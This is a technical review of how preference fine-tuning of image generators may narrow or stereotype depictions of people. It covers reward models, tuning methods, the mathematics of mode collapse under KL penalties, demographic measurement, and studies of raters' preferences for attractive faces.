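# Does preference fine-tuning homogenize depictions of people in image generators?

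## How preference tuning works and how depictions of people are measured

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train a base model on very large collections of captioned images from the web. Many then add preference tuning, which is further training to produce images people prefer, based either directly on human preferences or on a second model that predicts them. This is meant to make pictures look better and follow the prompt more closely, but it may also change who appears in them. After tuning, a generator could show a smaller variety of people or show certain groups in certain roles more often.

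*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses underspecified prompts such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", which ask for a person but leave gender, race and age open. If 100 runs of this prompt produce 40 doctors who look like women before tuning and 15 after, the tuning has changed how the generator depicts doctors, although no user asked for that.

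### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion or flow-matching models. Training a diffusion model involves adding noise to real images in small steps and teaching a neural network to remove it (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). To generate an image, the model starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, with the prompt as an extra input, until a clean image remains.

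Flow matching replaces the gradual noising with a straight line from an image, x₀, to noise, x₁. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the points on this line as x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns the line's direction, x₁ − x₀, and generation follows it backwards from noise to image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, generates an image in 40 steps by default.

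With a deterministic sampler, the same prompt, weights and starting noise always give the same picture, so the variety of doctors a generator can show for one prompt comes only from changing the noise. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, switched off their tuned weights during different parts of the denoising process and found that the early steps mostly determine content and the late ones fine detail. The early steps therefore probably determine the doctor's apparent gender.

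### From human choices to a reward score

Preference data are records of which of several generated images people chose or ranked higher. A reward model condenses such records into a single number for any image, usually together with its prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, turn the scores s(A) and s(B) of two images into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp s(A) / (exp s(A) + exp s(B))

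Two images with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and an image that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scoring network until these probabilities fit the choices raters made. The records don't include the reasons for those choices, so if raters tend to pick the picture with the younger face, the network can end up giving higher scores to youth as well as to sharp focus.

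Five scoring models recur throughout this literature, and they differ a good deal in what they learned from.

CLIP is the oldest and uses no preference data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP maps images and texts to points in a shared space, and how close an image is to its caption indicates how well they match.

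*LAION-5B* (2022) describes the LAION aesthetics predictor as a linear estimator on top of CLIP. It scores images without using the prompt. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), it was trained on ratings of photographs (the AVA dataset) and generated images (Simulacra). *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the ratings mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

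PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues trained further on 583,747 choices by 4,375 people. They used a free web application, where they wrote their own prompts and picked the better of two pictures or declared a tie.

For HPS v2, the second Human Preference Score, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors, 32 women and 25 men, most of them between 25 and 35. Their dataset contains 798,090 pairwise choices over 433,760 images, and 645,090 of the choices are for training. ChatGPT rewrote many of the prompts beforehand to remove style words. A later version, HPS v2.1, uses data that its makers have not released.

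*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model of the same name, built from BLIP, another image-and-text model. Recruited annotators rated pictures for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them, producing 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts.

All of these are loose proxies for taste. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, where random guessing scores 56.8%, PickScore predicts the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy. Human annotators who did not know what the user had in mind reached 68.0%, and the LAION predictor did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. A single score has to average over this much disagreement, and tuning then trains the generator toward that average.

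### Three routes from preferences to a tuned generator

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images. The probability of a whole image under a diffusion model is intractable, so, as *DeDPO* (2026) explains, the method compares noise predictions at single steps instead. Training adds noise to both images. For each image x, let d(x) be the tuned model's error in predicting that noise minus the base model's error on the same input. The loss is then

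−log σ(−β·[d(preferred) − d(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function and the constant β governs how closely the tuned model stays to the base. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the base more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, applies the method to base models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. It took only 4,000 and 2,000 training iterations respectively, and only small add-on weight matrices changed.

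Reward backpropagation needs a differentiable reward model, meaning one can compute how a slight change in the image would alter the score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) describe DRaFT, which passes that information back through the generation steps and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score. On the LAION aesthetics score, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The images improved at first, but with too much training they converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this with their method, AlignProp. When they passed the signal back through every step, the generator was giving the same image for every prompt within two training epochs. They now pass it back through a random number of steps, from 0 to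 50.

Group-based reinforcement learning treats generation as a series of decisions with one reward at the end. Flow-GRPO first adds randomness to each step of a flow model, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. It then generates a group of images for one prompt, scores each with the reward model and computes each image's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

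Training makes the steps that led to above-average images more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation gives four images with scores of 21.9, 22.0, 22.0 and 22.1 exactly the same advantages as four with scores of 12, 22, 22 and 32. So when the pictures in a group are otherwise about equally good, a tiny difference in how the reward model scores two faces can affect the update as much as a large difference would.

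Flow-GRPO includes a KL penalty, which discourages the tuned model from moving away from the base model's distribution. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up but visual diversity collapsed. Even so, the approach has spread quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025. The next section explains mathematically why optimizing for a reward reduces variety.

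### Narrowing and stereotype amplification

Narrowing, or homogenization, is a decrease in the variety of people shown for a given set of prompts. Stereotype amplification is a strengthening of the link between a group and a role or trait, relative to the base model. The two often occur together, and many writers treat them as the same thing, but either can happen without the other.

Studies mostly use four measures. In each, p_i is the share of images in which the person appears to belong to group i, and k is the number of groups.

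- **Demographic entropy** is H = −Σ p_i·log₂ p_i, in bits. It is zero when everyone belongs to one group and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all groups are equally common.
- **Simpson's diversity index** is 1 − Σ p_i², the probability that two randomly drawn images show people from different groups.
- **The gender proportion score** is (men − women) / (men + women). It runs from −1, all women, to +1, all men. A score of 0.5 means three men for every woman.
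- **Deviation from uniform representation** is p_i − 1/k, which is positive for groups that appear more often than an equal split would give.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applies the last three measures to video generators. Two invented cases show how these measures can give different results. In case A, tuning reduces the share of women in images for the prompt "a photo of a nurse" from 60% to 10%. In case B, images of doctors and nurses both show 50% women before tuning, but afterward the share is 10% for doctors and 90% for nurses.

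| Images | Women | Entropy (bits) | Simpson's index | Gender proportion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: nurses | 60% → 10% | 0.97 → 0.47 | 0.48 → 0.18 | −0.2 → +0.8 |
| Case B: doctors | 50% → 10% | 1 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.18 | 0 → +0.8 |
| Case B: nurses | 50% → 90% | 1 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.18 | 0 → −0.8 |
| Case B: both pooled | 50% → 50% | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 → 0 |

Case A shows narrowing without amplification. Variety drops by half, while the association of nursing with women weakens and then reverses. In case B, stereotyping grows sharply, but the pooled images are as mixed as before on every measure. The two gender proportion scores, +0.8 and −0.8, would also average to zero.

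An analyst therefore has to compute entropy within each prompt as well as over the whole set. In case B, the pooled entropy after tuning is 1 bit and the average within each role is 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits, up from zero before tuning, is the mutual information between role and gender, which measures how much knowing the role reduces uncertainty about the gender of the person in the picture.

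Deviation from uniform depends on how many groups the analyst counts, so raw shares are safer to compare. Cai and colleagues define seven ethnic groups, which makes the reference share 1/7, or 14.3%, and means no group can score below −0.143. But their results include −0.195 for Black people in the base video generator ModelScope, a value that fits a reference of 1/5. The reference appears to change again, from 1/5 to 1/4, between the base model VideoCrafter-2 and its tuned descendant T2V-Turbo-V1. The underlying White share is about 89% in both models, but the White score falls from 0.69 to 0.64, which could be mistaken for progress.

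Small samples make these measurements noisy. With ten images per prompt, the estimated share of women has a standard error of about 16 percentage points for a generator that shows men and women equally often. Reliable results for a single occupation require many more images or an average over many prompts.

### Choosing a reference point

The share of women among depicted doctors means little without a baseline. The most common baseline is parity, an equal share for every group. Cai and colleagues defend it as a diagnostic benchmark for neutral prompts and make no claim that it reflects real proportions. Labor statistics are an alternative. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare the scores that reward models give to men and women in different occupations with employment figures from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics to show whether the scores track the existing division of work.

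Comparing a generator with either reference shows how far its images are from that reference, but not why. For example, if 20% of the doctors a tuned generator depicts are women, it is 30 points short of parity. If the base model showed 35%, tuning made the shortfall worse, and if it showed 10%, tuning reduced it. Isolating the effect of tuning therefore requires running the base model on the same prompts with the same settings. The settings matter because they affect people's preferences too. Pick-a-Pic users usually favored images made at a guidance scale of 9, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, over images made at 3. If a study changes both the guidance scale and the weights, it can't separate their effects. Comparisons can also include models between the base and tuned versions. Clark and colleagues keep the tuning in separate add-on weights, which they rescale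 to move gradually from the base model to the tuned one.

The comparison is especially necessary because base models are skewed before any tuning. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early audit by Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that generators tended to depict "attractive" people as White and "poor" people as people of color. The survey also cites an analysis in which more than 80% of the "inmates" from Stable Diffusion had dark skin, although people of color make up less than half of the U.S. prison population. Newer work also suggests this skew. Abdel Magid and colleagues needed starting images of doctors from many demographic groups. They judged it inefficient to wait for base models to produce them from an underspecified prompt, so they searched for suitable starting noise instead.

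Human preferences also shape the base model. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected by the LAION aesthetics predictor, and Taylor and colleagues show that this filter changes which groups the captions mention. Comparing a model before and after preference tuning measures only what the later tuning adds, so it may understate the total effect of human preferences on the finished generator.

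### What a demographic classifier can tell

Because generated people have no self-reported identity, every figure for gender or race in this field describes perceived identity, the group to which a human annotator or a classifier assigns a face. The categories are coarse. Only six of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed covered more than two genders, and the classifiers of Cai and colleagues can return only "man" or "woman". A count with two categories might not change at all if tuning made androgynous faces disappear.

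Abdel Magid and colleagues classify generated faces using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. They average the CLIP features of each of eight groups and assign each generated face to the nearest average. The self-reports give the labels a firmer basis, though the labels still describe only appearance. Because several reward models are also built on CLIP, an image optimized for a CLIP-based score could drift toward one of the averages without a human viewer seeing a change of race or gender. Human annotators could check how often that happens.

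Classifier errors distort comparisons less when their rates stay the same before and after tuning. If a classifier mislabels 10% of men and 10% of women, a true fall from 60% to 10% women is measured as a fall from 58% to 18%, which is too small but in the right direction. Error rates that change with tuning are more serious because they can produce an apparent shift where there was none. If a generator shows exactly half women before and after tuning, a classifier might at first mislabel 5% of each gender. If tuning then adds softer light and smoother skin, the classifier might begin to mislabel 25% of the men while still mislabeling 5% of the women. The measured share of women would rise from 50% to 60%, though the true share stayed at 50%. Such style shifts are common. Clark and colleagues found that tuning on HPS v2 made images more colorful and less photorealistic.

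Cai and colleagues labeled videos by a vote of three vision-language models and checked the labels against three human annotators on 400 videos. The correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity. When they kept only the videos on which people and models agreed, the gender proportion score moved from 0.846 to 0.863, a statistically insignificant difference, which is good support for their gender results. The ethnicity labels are less reliable, with agreement on 83% of videos compared with 99% for gender. A shift of a few points in an ethnic group's share therefore needs human labels on both the base and the tuned output before anyone attributes it to tuning.

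## Why maximizing a reward narrows what a generator produces

Tuned generators can begin to give nearly the same picture for every seed. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that this collapse follows from the goal of maximizing expected reward, so a better reward model would not remove it. Clark and colleagues had instead taken the collapse as a sign that the reward models were deficient.

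### Maximizing reward alone

For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x, and r(x) the score of that image. The expected reward is the average score:

E[r] = Σ p(x)·r(x)

A generator's average score can't exceed the highest score any image gets, and it equals that score only if the generator never produces a lower-scoring image. If only one image has the top score, the optimal generator therefore produces that image whatever the starting noise, a result called the collapse lemma. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already made the same observation about language models.

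The objective does not reward variety, even among equally good images. If several images tie for the top score, producing only one of them scores as well as producing any mixture. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about text.

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by switching off random parts of the reward model during training, but the images collapsed even when more than 95% of it was off. Jena and colleagues show that the lemma still applies, because each image still has one fixed score when averaged over the random choices, and some image still has the highest score.

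The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution. A real network may not reach the optimum, especially if training changes only small add-on matrices. Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety with such matrices.

### What the KL penalty changes

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. With it, the generator maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(p ‖ p_base), where KL(p ‖ p_base) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x) / p_base(x))

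The KL divergence is zero when the tuned and base distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the optimum, define a candidate distribution

p\*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β·log(p\*(x)/p_base(x)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for the reward makes p_base cancel, which leaves an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses for the same purpose:

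E[r] − β·KL(p ‖ p_base) = β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum.

With a finite β, every image the base model could produce keeps some probability, and an image's share rises exponentially with its score. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the distribution shrinks to the single best image. This is the same result as the collapse lemma.

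The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the example of two outputs that are equally likely under the base model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting for language models, the output with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The optimum can therefore have almost no variety, even with a penalty that seems to protect it.

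### Two groups of people

Suppose that every picture for a prompt shows someone from group A or group B, and that all pictures of a group have the same score, r_A or r_B. Adding up p\* within each group and dividing removes Z:

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives this formula for groups of language-model outputs that share a strategy, and the same algebra applies to groups of faces. The change in a group's odds depends only on the ratio of the score gap to β. If the base model shows group A in 60% of pictures, group A's odds are 1.5. A score gap equal to β in group A's favor multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72, which raises them to 4.08 and group A's share to about 80%.

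| Score gap (r_A − r_B) ÷ β | Share of group A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36% | 0.94 |
| −0.41 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The first two rows show that a score gap can also increase variety. If the reward moderately favors the group that the base model shows less often, the split becomes more even, but a stronger preference makes that group the majority. Narrowing is most severe when the reward and the base model favor the same group.

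With no gap in reward between the groups, the factor is exp(0) = 1 and the split stays at 60/40 for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that any two outputs with equal rewards have the same probability ratio at the optimum as in the base model. In this simple setting, a reward can therefore worsen or reduce an existing skew only if it scores the groups differently.

Such a difference can come from features other than the faces, such as lighting. If the base model tends to draw women in soft studio light and men under office lamps, a reward model that scores only lighting, and scores soft light higher, will give the pictures of women a higher average score. An audit that compares a man and a woman in identical light would find no gap, but tuning would still change the share of women in the generated images.

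### Narrowing without an average gap

Scores also vary within a group, and this spread matters as well as the average. In general, the factor is the mean of exp(r/β) over the base model's pictures of A, divided by the same mean for B. The exponential gives extra weight to unusually high scores, so it favors the group with the wider spread. For bell-shaped score distributions with equal averages and standard deviations s_A and s_B, the factor is exp((s_A² − s_B²)/(2β²)). If s_A equals β and s_B is half of that, group A rises from 60% to 69%. Halving β while keeping both standard deviations fixed raises it to 87%.

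Collapse can narrow who appears even if the two groups' score distributions are identical. Suppose 200 occupations each have a 60/40 split in the base model, and β is so small that each prompt ends up with one picture. That picture shows someone from group A in about 60% of the occupations. Pooled over all prompts, the split is still about 60/40 and the entropy about 0.97 bits, but the entropy within each occupation has dropped to zero. Every plumber might be a man and every baker a woman, only because those pictures happened to score highest. The mutual information between occupation and gender would rise as sharply as if the reward model had encoded stereotypes.

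Training dynamics offer another route when there is no KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that chooses among a few outcomes. They show that

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. Say a generator produces good pictures of men 54% of the time, equally good pictures of women 36% of the time and failed pictures in the remaining 10%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.9 and both kinds of good picture have an advantage of 0.1. The men's term is 0.054 and the women's is 0.036, so men gain on women although the scores are equal.

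Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their equation implies limits. The drift slows as the failed pictures disappear, because the advantages shrink toward zero, and it reverses when both outcomes score below average. Their learner also adjusts each outcome separately, while an image generator uses the same weights for all of them. Still, they observed the effect in an actual training run, where the group-based method GRPO put most of its probability on one of several equally rewarded regions of a small grid.

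### Mode seeking in group-based reinforcement learning

Flow-GRPO makes many small updates to the generator and never computes p\*. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the target of one update, which is the current generator's distribution multiplied by exp(advantage) and rescaled to sum to one. This target has the same form as p\* with β equal to 1 and scores measured in standard deviations. The next update starts from the new distribution and shifts it again.

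These shifts multiply with each update. Suppose that pictures of group A score 0.1 standard deviations higher than pictures of group B, with the same spread in both, and that each update reaches its target. One update multiplies the odds of A by 1.11. Ten updates multiply them by e, which turns a 60/40 split into 80/20, and fifty raise A's share to 99.6%. Longer training thus acts like a smaller β. Real updates move only part of the way to their target, so a real run would need more of them. The analysis also includes a KL term relative to the old generator. Tan and colleagues describe it as a regularizer, but it has a plus sign in their formula, so it does not keep the generator close to the old one. Flow-GRPO does that by capping the size of each update.

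Tan and colleagues call the process mode-seeking. A mode is a peak of the distribution, such as one type of person in one type of scene. The update reduces KL(generator ‖ target), which is an average over pictures the generator produces, so pictures it never produces hardly count. If the target is half men and half women, and a generator shows only men but otherwise matches the target, KL(generator ‖ target) is just 1 bit, while KL(target ‖ generator) is infinite.

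GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this tendency applies only to models too simple to match the target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, it settled on one peak, but a flexible model trained the same way covered both. On their account, variety disappears mainly because a small β produces a target with one dominant peak. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the two views, a small β pushes a model that can't reach the ideal target toward high-reward distributions with fewer peaks. Image generators are very flexible networks, but developers often tune them through small add-on matrices, so both explanations could apply.

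Limited sampling adds to the problem, however flexible the network is. Flow-GRPO trains only on pictures the generator has just produced. If women appear in 2% of a generator's pictures of doctors, a group of 24 pictures has a 62% chance of containing none, and that group provides no direct signal about women. Liu, Li and colleagues show that the KL penalty has the same weakness because training estimates it from the same pictures. As some people stop appearing, the penalty does less to pull the generator toward the base model's depictions of them.

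### Early steps settle the composition

The order of denoising affects which of these changes reach the people in a picture. Prabhudesai and colleagues observed that early steps settle a picture's content and later steps its detail, and Jena and colleagues explain why. As noise is added, the difference between any two images shrinks relative to the noise until they can't be told apart. Generation runs this in reverse, so the choice between two very different pictures has to happen while the noise is still strong. Jena and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution that has peaks at −1 and +1. Denoising can take a very noisy point to either peak, but it takes a point with little noise only to the nearest one.

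*Critical windows* (2024) applies the idea to gender, using 200 Stable Diffusion 2.1 portraits of a laboratory technician. The experiment adds noise to each finished portrait, denoises it again and uses CLIP to check whether the apparent gender is the same. The gender matched in more than 80% of portraits with noise up to step 80, but in only about half with noise up to step 84. Gender is therefore settled in a narrow window near the noisy end of the process. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) reports a similar order for the same generator. Altering the unfinished image while it was still very noisy changed gender, pose and background, while later alterations changed details such as a belt's texture.

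If tuning altered only the late steps, the generator would probably keep most of the base model's mix of people and change their lighting, texture and finish. Annealed guidance, a remedy in a later section, relies on this by using the base model for the early steps and the tuned model for the late ones.

But restricting the training signal to late steps is not enough to preserve variety. Jena and colleagues passed the reward signal back through only the last step, and variety still collapsed. The same weights run at every step, so training on the last step also changes the first. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes a method that steers gender, age and race by changing the network's internal activity only after the first 15 steps, so strong enough pressure late in the process can evidently still override the early choice of who appears.

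### What the theory leaves to experiment

Published settings are a poor guide to the value of β in the formula for the optimum. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for text-to-image generation, and Tan and colleagues use 0.001 in their comparison runs. Because Flow-GRPO works with advantages instead of raw scores, putting 0.001 into the formula would mean that a gap of one hundredth of a standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of 22,000.

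The nominal weight can be misleading in other ways too. The KL divergence between finished images has no closed form in a diffusion model, so Jena and colleagues penalize an upper bound that adds up differences over the denoising steps. They also found that the best weight depends heavily on the generator. When they tuned on PickScore, Stable Diffusion XL produced high-quality images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

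Practical training also stops well short of the optimum. Tan and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of distinct images in a set. Over 100 images per prompt, the score was 5.14 for the base model, 2.82 after Flow-GRPO without a penalty and 3.64 with one. A generator at the theoretical optimum for such a small penalty would score close to 1. The scores measure variety across whole images, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss was in the people shown.

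Only the score gap between groups remains unknown, and it depends on what raters chose and what the reward models learned from those choices. Abdel Magid and colleagues test the effects of this gap directly by checking whether optimizing a picture for reward changes the perceived race or gender of the person shown when the prompt mentions neither.

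## What human raters prefer in pictures of people

The score gap between groups starts with raters' choices. Studies of those choices can reveal a bias that a reward model could learn, but they can't show whether the model learns it or whether a tuned generator then depicts different people.

### Ranking real faces presented as generated ones

Psychologists have long described an attractiveness halo effect, in which people credit good-looking people with unrelated merits like kindness or intelligence. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether the effect extends to judgments of image quality. They recruited 51 people through the recruitment platform Prolific and analyzed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half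 were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterward they rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set. Generated faces can have defects such as misshapen eyes or overly smooth skin. If the less attractive faces had more of these defects, an apparent preference for attractive faces might only be a preference for fewer defects. Real photographs have no generation errors, so a participant judging fidelity has little reason to favor one over the other.

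For each participant, Mannering and colleagues averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked photograph. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and when judging by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), but this result is less secure because the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Mannering and colleagues do not report the average differences themselves, so the size of the tendency is unknown.

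Comparing real photographs does not remove every difference in quality. The dataset labels none of the study's photographs as blurry, but flattering light or a better camera could make both the face more attractive and the picture better. Mannering and colleagues also acknowledge that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had just placed first. Ratings from a separate group would avoid this problem.

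How much preference fine-tuning narrows depictions also depends on whether people agree on which faces are attractive. The analysis uses each participant's own ratings, so it would give the same result if all 47 had different tastes. In pooled preference data, differing tastes would partly cancel out, and a reward model would mainly learn the tastes that raters share. The study also does not break down the rankings by the race, gender or age of the people in the photographs, so it is evidence that people prefer attractive faces, but not direct evidence that they prefer any demographic group.

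### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards such as LMArena rank image generators by showing users two pictures for the same prompt and asking which they prefer. LMArena converts the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side will win. To see how much attractiveness could affect such a ranking, Mannering and colleagues treated their participants' choices as matches between two teams, real photographs and generated faces. Both teams started at 1500 points, and the researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times with the matches in random order.

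In the first condition, the real team's faces were less attractive (average rating 34.1) than the generated team's (67.9). In the second, the real faces were more attractive (63.5) than the generated ones (53.7).

| Instruction | Attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones | Attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Generated lead by 117 | Generated lead by 3 |
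| Aesthetic preference | Generated lead by 131 | Real lead by 24 |
| Both | Generated lead by 124 | Real lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of matches, and a lead of 12 points to about 52%. The two conditions are not symmetric, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first and only 10 in the second. A straight line through the two combined results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. This estimate is rough because it rests on two data points, but it suggests that participants did not favor photographs for being real.

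Mannering and colleagues say they constructed these matches to reveal a possible weakness, not to measure error in existing leaderboards. Their choice of faces probably exaggerates the effect. They selected faces using attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking, and they paired faces with very different ratings, while two competing generators might produce similarly attractive faces.

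Still, tuning could greatly amplify even a moderate preference among raters. A 67% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.71 under the formula that turns two reward scores into a predicted choice. If a reward model learned that gap and tuning reached its theoretical optimum with β at 0.1, the odds of generating the favored kind of face would increase more than a thousandfold.

### Instructions and raters in the main datasets

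The effect of the instructions matters because the large preference datasets used different ones. Pick-a-Pic told its users only to "Click the image you personally prefer", as quoted by Mannering and colleagues. For HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS v2, Wu and colleagues asked contractors to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", along with image quality and fit to the prompt. Contractors were to rank a picture first if it was both more appealing and higher in quality, even if it matched the prompt less well. Under this rule, an attractive, sharp portrait of a young woman could beat a less appealing, lower-quality portrait of an old woman even when the prompt asked for an old woman.

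Xu and colleagues put less weight on taste in their criteria, which may help explain why Mannering and colleagues later found the weakest attractiveness effect in ImageReward. But one of those criteria, fidelity, can also include social norms. The guidelines list a person eating noodles with their hands as an error, alongside a unicorn with several horns.

Xu and colleagues also asked annotators to flag images that demean a protected group or present it as superior or inferior. The annotators flagged none, although people were the main subject of 3,360 of the 8,878 prompts. This check can't detect narrowing because it applies to one image at a time. A single picture of a male doctor isn't demeaning, even if nearly every doctor the model generates is a man.

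More recent annotation schemes also don't measure the variety of people across images. *Z-Reward* (2026), for example, describes separate scores for fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Separating the scores could help researchers isolate the influence of attractiveness.

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and did not report their age, gender or nationality. However, the dataset includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes using them to model the individual preferences of the 631 most active users. The same approach could show whether a preference for certain faces is widespread or comes from a few heavy users.

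Wu and colleagues published the gender, age and education of the contractors for HPDv2 but did not record who made each choice, so nobody can check whether the men and women chose differently. The contractors had no special training in art. They probably read Chinese, since Wu and colleagues paid them in yuan and warned them about mistakes in the machine translation of names. The ImageReward guidelines also mention Chinese translations of the prompts and advise annotators to search online for unfamiliar Western references. The LAION aesthetics predictor, by contrast, was trained mainly on ratings from English-speaking and Western raters, so these models do not all reflect the taste of a single population.

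Recruitment can also reduce disagreement before any model does. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants whose test answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and other annotators. *HPSv3* (2025), the successor to HPS v2, required prospective annotators to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main dataset, and training used only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%. This filter discards pairs on which tastes differ, so a slight preference for one type of face might disappear from the data, while a preference that nearly everyone shares would remain.

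Other projects have collected more informative ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) breaks down ratings of generated images' harmfulness by the raters' gender, age and ethnicity. A similar breakdown of preference ratings would show whether different groups favor different faces. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a community annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotator had apparently become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. This result comes from one annotator, so it only suggests that quick, untrained choices may miss such errors.

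### Men and women in existing preference data

Cai and colleagues looked for demographic preferences in raters' choices themselves. They used a language model to extract gender, ethnicity and activity from the captions in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, and three vision-language models to classify the people in the images. They kept the choices that involved any of 42 verbs, such as "bake" or "fish", which left 28,783 choices from HPDv2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

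The gender comparison used only pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. This is a good design because raters with no preference would choose each about half the time, regardless of how many men and women the generators produced overall. In HPDv2, raters favored men for 18 of the 26 verbs with usable pairs, while in Pick-a-Pic they favored women for 11 of 18.

Neither majority is strong evidence. If each verb's result were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. The counts also don't reflect how strongly raters favored one gender or how many pairs each verb had.

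The captions could also explain some of the results. Many of the HPDv2 prompts are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Kirstain and colleagues print ten such captions as examples, and eight specify gender, as in "A man is doing a trick on a skateboard". If a caption specifies a man, a rater who chooses an image of a man over one of a woman may only be following the prompt. Cai and colleagues do not mention limiting their analysis to captions that leave gender open.

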